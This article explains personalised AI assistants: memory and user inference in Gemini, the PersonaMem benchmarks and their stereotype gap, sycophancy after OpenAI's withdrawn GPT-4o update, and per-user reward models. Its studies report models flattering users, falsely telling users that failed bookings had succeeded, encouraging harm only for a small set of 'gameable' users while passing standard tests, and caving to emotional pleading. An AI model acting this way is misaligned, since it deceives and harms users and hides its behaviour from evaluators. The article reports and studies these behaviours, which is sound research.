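Gemini can draw on the widest range of data. With the user's permission, it reads Gmail, Photos, YouTube history and past searches. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini determines whether this data, or the user's instructions and past chats, would help with a given prompt. A user's files can exceed the million tokens (the word pieces a model reads) that Gemini 3 accepts at once. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google's engineers therefore developed "context packing", a method for finding and using only the relevant pieces. Users can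 turn personalization off for one chat or regenerate a reply without it. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google extended the memory of past chats to free users outside Europe in February 2026.

### A person or a type

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* acknowledges that such inference can go wrong. In its example, Gemini assumes from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user actually loves their son, who plays it. Google suggests correcting Gemini by telling it "I don't like golf", which leaves the user to judge whether its inferences are right.

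Group membership can mislead a model in the same way as the photos. When a person's tastes are typical of their group, a guess based on the group matches a guess based on their own history, so it is hard to tell which one the model made. Testing this requires a person whose habits differ from those of their group.

Ruth, an invented user, is a 74-year-old retired church organist. Over six months she asks a chatbot to soften a note to a neighbour about the noise from her drum machine, translate a question about a Berlin nightclub's opening hours, and shorten a message teasing a friend who left before the last DJ. She never writes that she likes techno. When she asks how to spend her birthday, a guess based on stereotypes would be a garden tour with afternoon tea, while a guess based on her past conversations would be a late club night and a hotel within walking distance.

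Suppose that one in 50 people who resemble Ruth on paper would prefer the club, and that each of her three hints is ten times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. If the hints are independent, the odds that she prefers the club are

(1/49) × 10ⁿ

where n is the number of hints the model has noticed and connected to the question. With no hints the probability is 2%, with one it is 17%, with two 67% and with three 95%. A model that picks up a single hint is therefore right to bet on the garden tour. For a preference on which the group is evenly split, one hint would already give 91%, and for a preference typical of the group the model needs no hints at all. So a model that often misses hints will do best on people who fit their type and worst on people like Ruth, even if it weighs the group statistics correctly.

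### How PersonaMem-v2 tests this

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) tested models on many users of this kind. The researchers took 1,000 short character descriptions from an existing collection and used GPT-5 to expand them into profiles covering work, education, relationships, values and health. They then used it to generate more than 20,000 preferences. Some fitted a stereotype of the persona, some went against it and some were neutral, while a further set concerned health or therapy. To check the stereotype labels, they showed GPT-5 each preference alone, asked which persona it most likely belonged to, and compared the guess with the real one.

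In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the researchers turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user was asking for something else. For example, a user might reveal a seasonal allergy while asking for help wording an email. The researchers then joined these conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens per user. Some preferences changed over time, and some messages expressed somebody else's tastes.

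At the end of the history, the user asks a new question and the model chooses among four answers. All four are reasonable but only one suits this user, so random guessing scores about 25%. The researchers discarded faulty questions, including those a model could answer without the history, and kept about 30%. The benchmark has 5,000 questions, based on 200 personas according to *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026). In a second format, the model writes its own answer and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge it.

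The evaluation covered six OpenAI models: the reasoning model o4-mini, two versions of GPT-4.1 (the full model and mini) and three of GPT-5 (Chat, mini and nano). Reported overall accuracy ranged from 37% to 48%, and the average across models depended heavily on the kind of preference.

| Kind of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
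| Goes against a stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stayed the same | 40.1% |
| Changed over time | 35.4% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Someone else's | 17.5% |

The models made some use of individual evidence, since they scored 33.0% on preferences that went against a stereotype, 8 points better than guessing. But they beat guessing by 24 points on preferences that fitted a stereotype.

Jiang and his co-authors take the gap as a sign that models rely on what is common in the population instead of on individual behaviour. Ruth's example suggests this could happen because a model gives the group too much weight, or because it weighs the group properly but misses the hints. Ruth gets the garden tour in both cases, but reading the hints better would be enough to fix only the second.

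The 17.5% average is worse than guessing, although results varied widely. The low score is probably because the models favored the option that suited the other person. Someone who once asked for a birthday message for a vegetarian sister would then get vegetarian recipes. This is the same mistake as in the golf example, and a memory system that saves "vegetarian" under the user's name would repeat it in every later chat.

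### Why a shorter history did not help

Jiang and colleagues also lengthened the histories to 128,000 tokens by adding conversations unrelated to the user's preferences, about debugging code and solving mathematics problems. Cutting the histories back to 32,000 tokens did not significantly raise the models' scores, as it should have if the models were losing the hints in the extra text. The highest scores came from GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which are strong at reasoning. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is interpreting and combining the hints. For example, a model might be able to quote Ruth's note about the drum machine but still not connect it with her birthday.

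This rules out length as the main problem, at least up to 128,000 tokens, but assistants may still have trouble finding the right passage. Debugging sessions are easy to recognise as irrelevant, but real histories also contain errands for relatives and idle what-if questions, which look much more like evidence about the user. The shorter history also still held all the user's other preferences, so an assistant could have missed the relevant hint among them.

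The result matters for products that condense chats, because the system still has to interpret the chats, but does so earlier, when it writes the summary. If the summary of Ruth is "retired organist, enjoys music", the evidence for the club is already lost by the time she asks about her birthday.

### Do training and newer models close the gap?

Training can improve this kind of inference considerably. Jiang and his colleagues took Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 18,000 questions about personas that do not appear in the test. It reached 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, while GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%. Another version learned to keep a written memory. It read the history in chunks and updated the memory after each one:

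Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here Cᵢ is the latest chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the memory so far and f is the model. The memory was limited to 2,048 tokens, and the model had to answer from it without seeing the history again. This version scored 55.2%, so after training had rewarded the model for writing useful summaries, a summary one-sixteenth the length of the history lost nothing that mattered for the test.

The paper does not split the trained models' scores by kind of preference, so neither result shows that the stereotype gap shrank. The gain could have come mostly from users who fit their stereotype. GPT-5 wrote the training questions and the test, so the small model may have partly learned how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference. A version trained only on multiple-choice questions did 13.1% worse when it had to write its own answers, which suggests that recognising a suitable answer and producing one are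 different skills.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), by most of the same team, tests newer models on a broader benchmark that covers social media feeds, calendars and messages as well as chats. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 53.7% overall, but the tasks are too different to compare this with the earlier percentages. On questions where it helped to understand a user's unstated motives, the systems scored between 41.9% and 65.5%. A short written memory again did well. For ordinary personalized replies, GPT-5.5 scored 57.7% with a memory that kept each query to about 3,600 tokens, and 46.6% when it read the full history, at about 294,000 tokens. This benchmark does not separate typical from untypical preferences either.

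*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model checked whether the three facts supported each claim about the user. In every model, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, between 35% and 49% of the claims had no support. On average, 10.5% of all claims were stereotypes, such as a modern, functional apartment for a software engineer. Another 31.1% were inventions, such as warm lighting and a few plants. So when models have little evidence about a user, they more often invent details that would suit almost anyone than rely on stereotypes about the user's group.

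The tasks account for part of this, since describing an unseen apartment requires inventing details. Unsupported claims made up 57.8% of all claims in the apartment task and 27.0% in the gift task. All 12 models also made fewer unsupported claims about users who defied a stereotype (37.0%) than about users who matched one (44.8%). An unusual fact may make a model more careful. That would help Ruth, although a model could avoid baseless claims about her and still plan a birthday that doesn't suit her.

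When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong, so the models can evidently tell evidence from guesswork when asked to. The researchers suggest that memory systems label each entry as stated or inferred, and treat inferences without evidence as hypotheses. In a small pilot with two personas, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that entry after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The model had been instructed to keep earlier entries, so the result may overstate the problem.

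Wrong guesses also affect which options a user sees. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that personalization amplified social stereotypes and left out useful suggestions, and that the missing suggestions differed between groups. The assistant might leave the club off Ruth's list entirely.

### What simulated users cannot show

In PersonaMem-v2, a stereotype is whatever GPT-5 associates with a persona. The six tested models come from the same company as GPT-5 and may share those associations, which could make the gap larger than it would be for real people. The conversation history also always contains a hint about each preference tested, whereas real users may never reveal the preference that matters.

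Simulated users also can't show how often real preferences go against stereotypes. Suppose that 40% of preferences fit a stereotype, 50% are neutral and 10% go against one. With the accuracies above, overall accuracy would be 43.7%. If the shares were 30%, 50% and 20%, it would be 42.1%. Doubling the share of preferences that, like Ruth's, go against a stereotype would lower overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, so a company that tracked only that figure would hardly notice how badly it served the people who hold them.

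PersonaMem-v3 is closer to real behaviour because it starts from more than a million records of what people liked, watched or skipped on social media. But to protect privacy, the underlying dataset uses artificial users, drawn from pools of about ten similar people. Jiang and colleagues then sampled race, gender and sexual orientation separately from this behaviour. A persona's demographic group therefore isn't taken from the people whose behaviour it reproduces, so the benchmark can't show whether models stereotype real members of a group.

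Neither benchmark tests ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as people use them, with the companies' own summaries and a user who can object. Correction helps when the mistake is obvious, such as when Gemini suggests golf to someone who dislikes it, but it helps less when the answer is merely typical. Ruth might find the garden tour pleasant and never learn that her messages pointed to something she would have liked more.

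## How personalised assistants affect agreement and advice

An assistant that has learned a user's tastes has probably also learned her opinions, her worries and what she hopes to hear. Following her tastes is helpful when she asks for a club recommendation, but if she asks whether she was right to shout at her neighbour, pleasing her may mean telling her something false. How often an assistant tells users false things to please them depends on what it knows about them and what its training rewarded. OpenAI changed both in a single update in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

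### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fuller of the company's two accounts of a GPT-4o update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

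The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can be enough for this. Suppose a user announces a plan to leave a steady job and live off day trading. The primary reward scores a cautious reply 0.3 higher than an encouraging one, while the ratings score the encouraging reply 0.8 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, encouragement wins as soon as

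0.8w > 0.3(1 − w)

which means w > 0.27. At a weight of 0.25 training favours caution, and at 0.30 it favours encouragement. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published no weights.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' feedback. The user trial also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem caused by using those ratings as a reward in training.

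In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to let users give real-time feedback that directly influenced their conversations and choose from several default personalities, which arrived that August as the presets. Choosing a personality helps people who dislike flattery avoid it, but doesn't help people who enjoy it. On 2 May, OpenAI made more relevant promises, to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking one.

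### Earlier experiments with user approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this kind of training can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their method uses single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no preference pairs.

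Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted to hear it. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. When asked about politics, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

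The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% and gave harmful encouragement only to them. As long as the model can tell users apart, the best-scoring policy treats gameable users differently, however few there are. Suppose a harmful reply earns one point more than an honest one from a gameable user and one point less from anyone else. Compared with giving everyone honest replies, giving everyone harmful replies would change the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving them only to gameable users would change it by +0.02.

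Safeguards worked poorly. Safety examples made little difference in the therapy chats, even when they made up 75% of the training data. A second model that filtered out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of their trips. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before its training. Williams and colleagues expected all these effects to worsen if each user had a separate adapter.

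The researchers simulated their users, and in some scenarios these users rewarded harm more readily than real people would. The researchers reply that the result requires only a few real people who do the same. It therefore matters how strongly real people reward agreement, and when.

### How strongly people reward agreement

In the October 2026 paper *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a team at Meta graded the answers in three large collections of human preferences by how far they validated what the user had said, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

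The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers play the user; 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions; and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers most often validated the user equally. The difference was also often largest when the user was right, and agreeing was therefore correct. Human feedback in general does not seem to teach models to flatter.

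When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The overall gap in Chatbot Arena was 7.8 points for low-stakes questions and 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Of the three groups, these voters are the most like ChatGPT users rating answers thumbs up or down, since they judge answers to their own questions. Paid annotators judging on a stranger's behalf may have less reason to want agreement.

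AI judges can also encourage sycophancy. The Meta team asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rules that emphasised a value and some with rules that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10, and for supportiveness it reached 6 points. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to increase sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

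### What a profile does without further training

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Researchers have since tested this by adding information about the user to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not hint that the person asking was at fault.

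| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations, even though it contained only information already in them. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Knowledge of the user did matter in a second test, where models wrote political explanations. The explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model could guess those views correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on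 a four-point scale.

The Meta team ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to elicit inappropriate agreement with a specific synthetic user. Putting that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so extra text alone did not cause the increase. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers suggest that memory systems should leave out the profile when a task calls for correction.

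An assistant with memory can also wrongly agree that a user told it something. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, includes questions about things the user never mentioned, to test whether the assistant claims to remember them.

### Tone and belief in nine models

A reply can be gentle and still tell the user they are wrong, so Kelley and Riedl (March 2026) measured affective and epistemic alignment separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Affective alignment covers emotional behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings and phrasing advice tentatively. Epistemic alignment is the extent to which the model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position.

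The study tested nine models on five datasets. GPT-4o wrote 500 short user descriptions from randomly drawn ages, jobs, incomes and personality traits. Each model answered every question with and without one of these descriptions, and had no instructions on how to use it. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the two replies had more of a given quality. If the description had no effect, GPT-4o mini would pick the personalized reply half the time.

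| Task | Quality compared | Personalized reply had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Tentative phrasing | 70.0% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgement | Tentative phrasing | 68.3% |
| Moral judgement | Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 50.9% |
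| Moral judgement | Blame assigned to the user | 50.3% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

When models advised users on personal problems and moral disputes, personalization made their replies warmer and more tentative. It did not change whom they blamed in the disputes, but it led them to question the user's view of personal problems more often. In debates, where the models acted as peers, personalization made them concede more, even though the users' randomly assigned traits, such as age or income, gave them no reason to change their position on topics such as biofuel.

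Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the role the model infers from the task. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose the problem. For example, if an adviser is told that a user who fears buyer's remorse is also anxious and careful, it might suggest that the worrying is the real issue. A peer has a relationship to protect, so the same details make disagreement riskier. Kelley and Riedl propose, but did not test, that models learned both patterns from human writing.

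The evidence that advisers stay independent is stronger than the evidence that peers yield. In the debates, the judge had to treat words like "might" and "perhaps" as signs of openness, but the advice tasks counted the same words as tentative phrasing. Part of the 70.4% may therefore reflect the change of tone that appeared everywhere, rather than yielding.

A better test of yielding is whether a model abandons its position. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a view for ten rounds while another copy attacked it. Describing the opponent to the defender did not make the defender change sides more often, and if anything it held out slightly better. When the opponent also argued from personal experiences and emotional stakes, the defender's odds of changing sides were about 2.4 times as high as against ordinary arguments. In a similar test, the model was supposed to help someone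 reach a long-term goal while they pleaded for an easier way. Personal pleading multiplied the odds of giving in by about 4.6, while the description alone again had no effect.

The result was similar for questions with a correct answer. When a user claimed to strongly believe a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding a user description made the drop only one point larger in each subject. This fits the Meta team's finding that a profile unrelated to the user's claim has little effect. Unlike a real memory, which often contains the belief at issue, a random description gives a model nothing specific to agree with.

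### Five days of relationship advice

All these experiments measure what models write. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a randomized trial by Google DeepMind, examined the effect on people. It analysed 992 participants who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of each participant's earlier sessions. The second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long survey about the participant's personality, values, work and life events. The third group's chatbot had no prior information about them.

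Participants in the first two groups noticed the personalization clearly, but results varied more from day to day than between groups. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Outcome | Change with each further session | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | None found |
| Perceived competence | +0.15 | None found |
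| Perceived usefulness | +0.12 | None found |
| Personal facts and feelings disclosed, counted in messages | +0.13 | Rose faster with memory, by a further 0.08 per session |
| Willingness to take the advice | +0.08 | Lower on day one, by 0.35 with memory and 0.41 with the survey |

People therefore came to feel closer to the chatbot at about the same rate whether or not it retained information from previous days. The conversations may have deepened partly because of their topics, which ranged from an ideal relationship to a difficult talk the participant needed to have. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of thinking about relationships for five days.

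Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were less willing to take advice from the personalized chatbots because they resist a machine that seems to know them too soon. This could explain the survey group's result, since that group's willingness then rose faster than the baseline group's and closed about half the gap by day five. It cannot explain the memory group's result, because on day one the chatbot had no memories to use. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions to personalize may be responsible. In the published prompts, only the personalized chatbots are also told to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. As in Jain's experiment, the instructions may have had more effect than the information about the user.

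Personalization made a statistically significant difference in only one planned comparison, which concerned advice from other people. By the end, participants in the memory and baseline groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice than they had before. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts did not decline, and its comfort with asking experts was 0.29 standard deviations above the baseline group's. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations can take a friend's place.

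Personalization did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a task designed to detect over-reliance, or regret what they had shared. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this was one of many unplanned comparisons and could be due to chance. The trial did not measure whether the chatbots agreed with people too readily, so it cannot show how a personalized chatbot that flatters people would affect them.

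### Whether satisfaction is the wrong target

*Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, by Tolety, Mika and colleagues, makes the general case against judging personalization by user satisfaction. Companies want to keep their users, so they judge a tailored model by ratings, continued use and comparisons between versions. People often like answers that are simple, comforting or in line with what they already believe. A model that maximises those measures will therefore learn to agree with users, even if nobody intended it to. The danger is greatest for subjective questions, because there is no answer key to check whether the model has merely echoed the user.

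One objection is that people will notice an assistant that always agrees and move to a better one. Tolety and colleagues reply that some people cannot switch, for example because their employer chose the model, and that one person often cannot tell a good fit from a reinforced bias. They point to social media, where echo chambers formed even though users were free to leave. The April 2025 update partly supports each side. Complaints and early usage revealed the problem within three days, but users in the earlier trial had liked the same model.

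OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help where bad advice has visible consequences. Someone who loses their savings may become less satisfied with the assistant that encouraged them. But in DeepMind's trial, people rated even the chatbot without personalization as more useful each day. Satisfaction can grow through familiarity, so a rating given after a month doesn't measure only the quality of the advice.

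A more promising reply is that an assistant can adapt its manner to the user without changing the substance of its answers. Tolety and colleagues think only the style should vary when a question has a correct answer. In the nine-model study, replies about moral disputes became gentler but blamed the user as much as before, which shows that this approach can work. GPT-5.1 in Jain's test and Claude Opus 4.6 in Meta's agreed hardly any more often with a user's profile than without one.

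The separation between manner and substance can fail in two ways. First, training a model to change its manner can also change its substance. Lujain Ibrahim and two co-authors reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models trained to be warm can become less accurate and more sycophantic. Second, Kelley and Riedl warn that people may take a validating, tentative reply as agreement even when a careful reading shows that it isn't.

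Even with perfect control over style, developers would still have to decide how an assistant should answer subjective questions. If Ruth asks whether to forgive her neighbour, her values ought to affect the answer, but her wish to hear that she did nothing wrong should not. A system that learns only from her approval cannot separate the two, because a thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer fits her values or flatters her.

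When all users share one reward model, other people's ratings dilute the influence of any one user's liking for flattery. A reward model trained on one person's approval would learn that liking as accurately as it would learn a preference for short answers, and improving its accuracy would only tailor the flattery more closely to that person.

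## Learning a separate reward for each user

A reward model needs examples of a person's choices to learn their tastes, but most people supply very few. Several research groups therefore train most of the model on pooled data from many people and fit only a small part to each person's own comparisons.

### One reward model per user

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on only one simulated user's choices and found that it needed more than 500 preference pairs to reach full performance. With 5 to 40 pairs, the best approach was to leave the underlying language model unchanged and train only a final layer, but the resulting model still predicted poorly.

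Fifteen comparisons are too few to determine one user's reward, mainly because the reward model has so many weights to set. It converts a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and calculates the score from it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the list may have 4,096 numbers, so even a simple weighted sum has 4,096 weights. Fifteen comparisons place only fifteen constraints on them, so many different settings of the weights will fit all fifteen choices but give different predictions for a sixteenth.

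### A hidden vector for each user

Variational preference learning (VPL) uses the same procedure to read every user's comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks together. The first, an encoder, takes embeddings of a user's comparisons and returns the mean and spread of a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. The second takes z and the embedding of a new answer and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry formula still gives the probability of a choice, but the score is now r(x, y, z), so it depends on the user.

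Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log P(user's choice | z)] − KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p is a standard distribution fixed in advance, and the average is over values of z drawn from q. The first term rewards vectors that help predict the user's other choices. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and stops the encoder from giving every user an arbitrary code that would be meaningless for new users. The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder computes z from a few comparisons in one pass. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) reimplemented VPL and set the spread of q to zero at this stage so that the same person always gets the same scores.

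Poddar and her co-authors found that the scores for different values of z ended up on very different scales, because comparisons fix only the difference between two scores. This mismatch disrupts the training of a policy that has to serve everyone, a problem that a shared reward model doesn't have. In their simulated robot tasks, they replaced the raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer an outcome to the alternatives, which always lies between 0 and 1.

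For language models, they simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities. One simulated user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. After 2 to 8 survey answers, a VPL reward model built on the small model GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices, while a shared model predicted 49.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which left a shared model almost nothing to learn from. VPL still outperformed the shared model when a quarter of the survey answers were flipped at random, but only matched it when half were.

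A plot of the hidden vectors showed a separate cluster for each of the two user types, so VPL had distinguished between two known types. This is still some way from learning an individual's preferences, as Poddar and colleagues recognised when they named the lack of realistic data from diverse users as their main limitation.

### Shared features and personal weights

Reward factorization leaves even less to the individual. The score is

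r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u,1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_u,K φ_K(x, y)

where φ is a network that gives every answer K numbers, called features, and w_u holds the K weights of user u. Everybody shares φ. Only w_u is personal, and K is usually below ten.

Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF, for personalization via reward factorization. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to recommender systems. A film recommender, for example, starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each user, a column for each film, and most cells empty. If tastes have a simple structure, a few numbers per user and a few per film are enough to fill in the rest. A language model can write too many answers to give each one a column, so LoRe and PReF replace the film's stored numbers with a network that computes features for any answer.

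Learning φ and the weights together is delicate because the data don't determine a unique solution. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the scores unchanged, as do many less obvious transformations. PReF starts from a decomposition of the table of recorded choices that extracts its dominant patterns, and then penalises large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues dropped either step, results varied much more between training runs.

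Adding a new user is easy by comparison. The system keeps φ fixed and looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ log σ(w · d), with d = φ(chosen answer) − φ(rejected answer)

which is ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns.

PReF allows any number as a weight, and a negative weight means that the user dislikes the feature. LoRe requires weights that are nonnegative and sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of K reference reward functions. If one of these functions rewards brevity, representing a user who dislikes brevity requires another that rewards length.

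### A worked example

Suppose the system has two features, brevity and the use of examples, and gives Ruth, a new user, the starting weights w = (0.4, 0). It predicts that she will prefer a short answer to a long one with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%, which matches the hundred users in the earlier example. Whether an answer uses examples doesn't affect the prediction. Ruth then makes three comparisons.

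| Ruth chose | Over | d (brevity, examples) | Probability the system gave her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long answer with examples | A short answer without | (−1, 1) | 40% |
| A long answer without examples | A short answer without | (−1, 0) | 40% |
| A short answer with examples | A short answer without | (0, 1) | 50% |

Each step of the fitting moves the weights in the direction of d, and by more when the choice was a surprise:

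w ← w + α Σ (1 − p) d

Here p is the probability in the last column and α is the step size. With α = 0.5, the new weights are

(0.4, 0) + 0.5 × [0.6(−1, 1) + 0.6(−1, 0) + 0.5(0, 1)] = (−0.2, 0.55)

The first comparison changed both weights because it didn't show whether Ruth wanted the length or the examples. The other two comparisons each varied one feature and changed one weight.

Ruth now asks how to program a drum machine, and the policy drafts three answers.

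| Answer | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two lines, barely an example | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.36 | −0.125 |
| B: medium length, some examples | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| C: long, many examples | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.475 |

The order has reversed, and the estimated chance that Ruth prefers C to A has risen from 42% to 65%. That confidence is fairly modest, as it should be after three answers. More steps on the same comparisons would keep moving the weights in the same direction until a penalty on large weights stopped them.

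### Choosing the questions, and a test on 28 people

Ruth's comparisons were a good set because they separated the two features. PReF seeks out such comparisons by calculating, after each choice the user makes, which weights are still uncertain and generating two responses that differ in exactly the features those weights apply to. With 15 comparisons chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

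Shenfeld and colleagues then tried PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 30 comparisons. The researchers used the first 15 to learn the volunteer's weights and the last 15 to test the result, but the volunteers didn't know this. Each test comparison was between GPT-4o's default answer and a version personalised by PReF. The personalised answer won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some people preferred it nearly every time, while another group was close to indifferent.

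That is a real gain from 15 clicks, but part of the 67% may come from the answers having been revised at all, rather than from a better fit to the user. The personalised answers were all revisions of the default ones, and the study did not compare the default answers with revisions in a randomly chosen style.

A second experiment compared PReF with written instructions, using the system prompts that participants in PRISM, a dataset of real conversations, had written for themselves. Answers written under those prompts beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF reached 76.7% after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. However, AI models playing the participants made the comparisons that PReF learned from, and an AI judge rather than people picked the winners, which gives PReF an advantage because it had seen such choices before.

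### The people behind FSPO's 70%

Few-shot preference optimization, or FSPO, shares an entire language model. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, place a user's past comparisons in the prompt, as plain in-context learning does, but they also train the model to make use of them. At each training step they draw a user, show the model some of that user's comparisons, and adjust its weights so that it predicts another choice by the same person. Over many users, the model gets better at adapting to someone it has never met. As in direct preference optimization, the policy's own probabilities provide the score:

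r(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is the model before this training, and the user's comparisons form part of x.

Learning a separate reward for each user requires comparisons from many users, so the researchers generated more than a million synthetic comparisons. They prompted a model for several viewpoints on each question before it wrote the answers, which produced more varied pairs than random sampling. They also added detail to each persona until it determined which answer that person would choose. Optionally, the model writes a description of the user before answering.

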